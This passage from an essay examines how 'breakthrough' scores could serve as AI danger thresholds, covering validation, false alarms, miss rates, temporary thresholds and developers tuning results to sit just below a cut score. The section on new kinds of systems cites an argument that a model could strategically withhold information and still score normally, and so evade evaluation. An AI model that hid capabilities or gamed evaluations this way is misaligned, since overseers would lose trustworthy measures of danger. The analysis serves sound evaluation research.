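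Models that have not crossed the line are easier to find, but the choice of models can make a test's specificity look better than it is. Almost any test would correctly place a small model from several years ago below the line. The false alarms that matter would come from strong models just short of the line, so researchers would have to include enough of those.

### A high score as a trigger

A developer could use the breakthrough score only to trigger a full dangerous-capability assessment, and base its decision on that assessment. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar role for training computation, which developers can forecast early.

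For this use, the developer would not have to prove that the score measures insight rather than a mixture of skills, since no model would face restrictions because of what the score is called. The link to harm would only have to be plausible, because the full assessment would test it directly. The cut score could be approximate, and the developer could set it according to how many assessments it could run.

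The verdicts would still have to be stable, or the test would select models for assessment almost at random. The score would also have to add information beyond training computation and general benchmark results, which developers already have for their models. If it flagged the same models as a general benchmark, there would be no reason to run the test.

The miss rate would also matter if a low score allowed a model to skip the assessment. In the invented 5% example, 135 of the 1,000 models would go on to the assessment. Suppose the assessment identifies 90% of the dangerous models it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test. It would flag about 41 models, 36 of them correctly, so 88% of the final flags would be right, compared with 30% from the first test alone. But 14 of the 50 dangerous models would not be flagged, including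 10 that had skipped the assessment.

The safest rule is that a high score can add an assessment but a low score can never cancel one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives full credit only if developers state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose these ranges before running the test. Its example of a result that can rule out a capability is poor performance on a very easy test. But a breakthrough test is extremely hard. Nearly every competent scientist would fail to invent relativity, so failing such a test rules out very little.

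### Whether to wait for full validation

An advocate can reply that the programme would take too long, because a study of later discoveries could last for years and the models in it would be obsolete before it ended. Ordinary testing is also getting slower. Palazzolo reports in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* that models quickly reach the top of new benchmarks, and that evaluating a model can take hours or days because models can now work on one task for that long. If a dangerous model might arrive before such a study ends, a rough alarm could be more useful than waiting for a validated one.

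This is a good reason to act on high scores before the studies are complete, provided that the action is easy and reversible, such as an extra assessment, but it gives little reason to trust low scores. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably run evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions behind them, but should not then use the results to argue that a system is safe. An unvalidated test can make a developer feel falsely secure, and the developer might then drop a precaution it would otherwise have kept.

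False alarms also do harm. In the 5% example, 95 of the 135 flagged models are harmless, and restricting them could delay new medicines or better defences against the attacks that worry regulators. Gekker and colleagues add that overly strict evaluations can make people lose trust in a test and ignore it when a real danger appears.

Barnett and Thiergart propose making developers justify the assumptions behind their tests, and letting regulators stop development when they fail to. Developers would then gain nothing by leaving a test unvalidated. But the rule would also stop a great deal of harmless work, because Barnett and Thiergart consider several of the assumptions impossible to justify at present. A less drastic solution is a temporary threshold. The developer would publish the cut score, the studies under way and the results that would make it abandon the score, and the threshold would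 lapse on a fixed date unless the evidence supported it. In the meantime, the threshold could reasonably be used to trigger assessments, but it should not be used to declare any system safe.

### Training towards the score

Once a score matters, developers will train and select models with it in mind. *Lecture 12* of the RLHF Book's course on training language models notes that every training decision in the course, from the mix of data to which version ships, rests on benchmark numbers.

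Choosing which version of a model to report can by itself distort a score. Suppose that a developer tests 20 versions that all have a true score of 50, and that the test's random error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 59 on average. A developer who wanted to stay below a cut score could instead report the worst, which will score about 41 on average. Either version would score about 50 if it were tested again on new questions.

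Training on similar tasks has a more lasting effect. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if an instrument does not measure the ability developers care about, further training can become "teaching to the test". A model trained on hundreds of historical breakthroughs could learn to reject the established theory because that is usually the expected answer. It would then correctly reject Newtonian gravity to explain Mercury's orbit, but would also reject it for Uranus, whose unexpected motion was caused by Neptune, then undiscovered.

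Practice might also produce real insight, which should show in better work on open problems. In either case, examiners would need a steady supply of new questions. Rediscovery tests have a serious weakness here, because there are few breakthroughs on the scale of relativity and each one becomes training material after its first use. Prediction tests can draw on new findings every month.

A danger threshold would also give developers conflicting incentives. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes evaluation as adversarial because someone may have a strong incentive to push the number up or down. A high breakthrough score would attract customers and investors, but a score above the threshold could block the model's release. The most profitable score would be just below the threshold. If many models started to score there, regulators would have reason to suspect that developers were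 aiming for it.

### When the next model is a different kind of system

A test can also stop working without anyone trying to defeat it. Lun Wang, a former Google DeepMind researcher, argued in 2026 that most benchmarks and safety evaluations assume that the next model will be a stronger version of the current one. If it is something different, he wrote in a blog post quoted by Gizmodo, "our entire evaluation infrastructure breaks silently". His example is a model that, at some scale, becomes able to withhold information strategically to achieve its goals. Existing tests would still give such a model normal-looking scores.

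A breakthrough test could fail in this way without any deception. Suppose researchers validated it on models that explain their ideas in words, with judges who look for insight in the explanation. A later system might work almost entirely in computer-checked proofs and explain very little. It could solve problems that no earlier model could solve and still get a low score. This concern is realistic because mathematicians have checked some of the AI-written proofs of 2026 but do not yet fully understand them.

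Wang's argument is difficult to act on, because developers may not know that a model is a different kind of system until they have studied it. He calls for "self-evolving evaluations" that would be ready before self-evolving models are. A more modest precaution is to repeat a small part of the validation programme whenever a developer substantially changes a model's architecture, training method or harness. If the score no longer predicted how well the new model did on open problems, it would mean little, whether high or low. A major discovery by a low-scoring model should also prompt a review of the test.

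### The four kinds of score compared

The table applies these demands to the kinds of breakthrough score that researchers have proposed so far. "Untested" means that none of the main studies of that kind of score reports a direct test of the demand.

| Demand | Rediscovery tests | Prediction tests | Open-ended discovery tests | Novelty ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition fixed in advance | Yes, with disputed cases | Yes, but only for surprising findings | Partly; covers ordinary research too | No; raters decide |
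| Insight separate from general ability | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Stable verdicts | Untested | No; judges changed the ranking | Doubtful; judges' tools changed the scores | No; raters often disagree |
| Prediction of later discoveries | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Measured link to a threat model | None | None | None | None |
| Cut score based on the costs of error | None | None | None | None |

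Open-ended discovery tests are the most promising trigger for further assessment. The strongest current models can take them, the tasks resemble real research, and specialists can keep writing new problems. The test designers would first have to check the automated verdicts against human experts' verdicts and show that the scores provide information that a general benchmark doesn't. Rediscovery tests are less suitable because the model that takes the test is never the one a developer plans to release.
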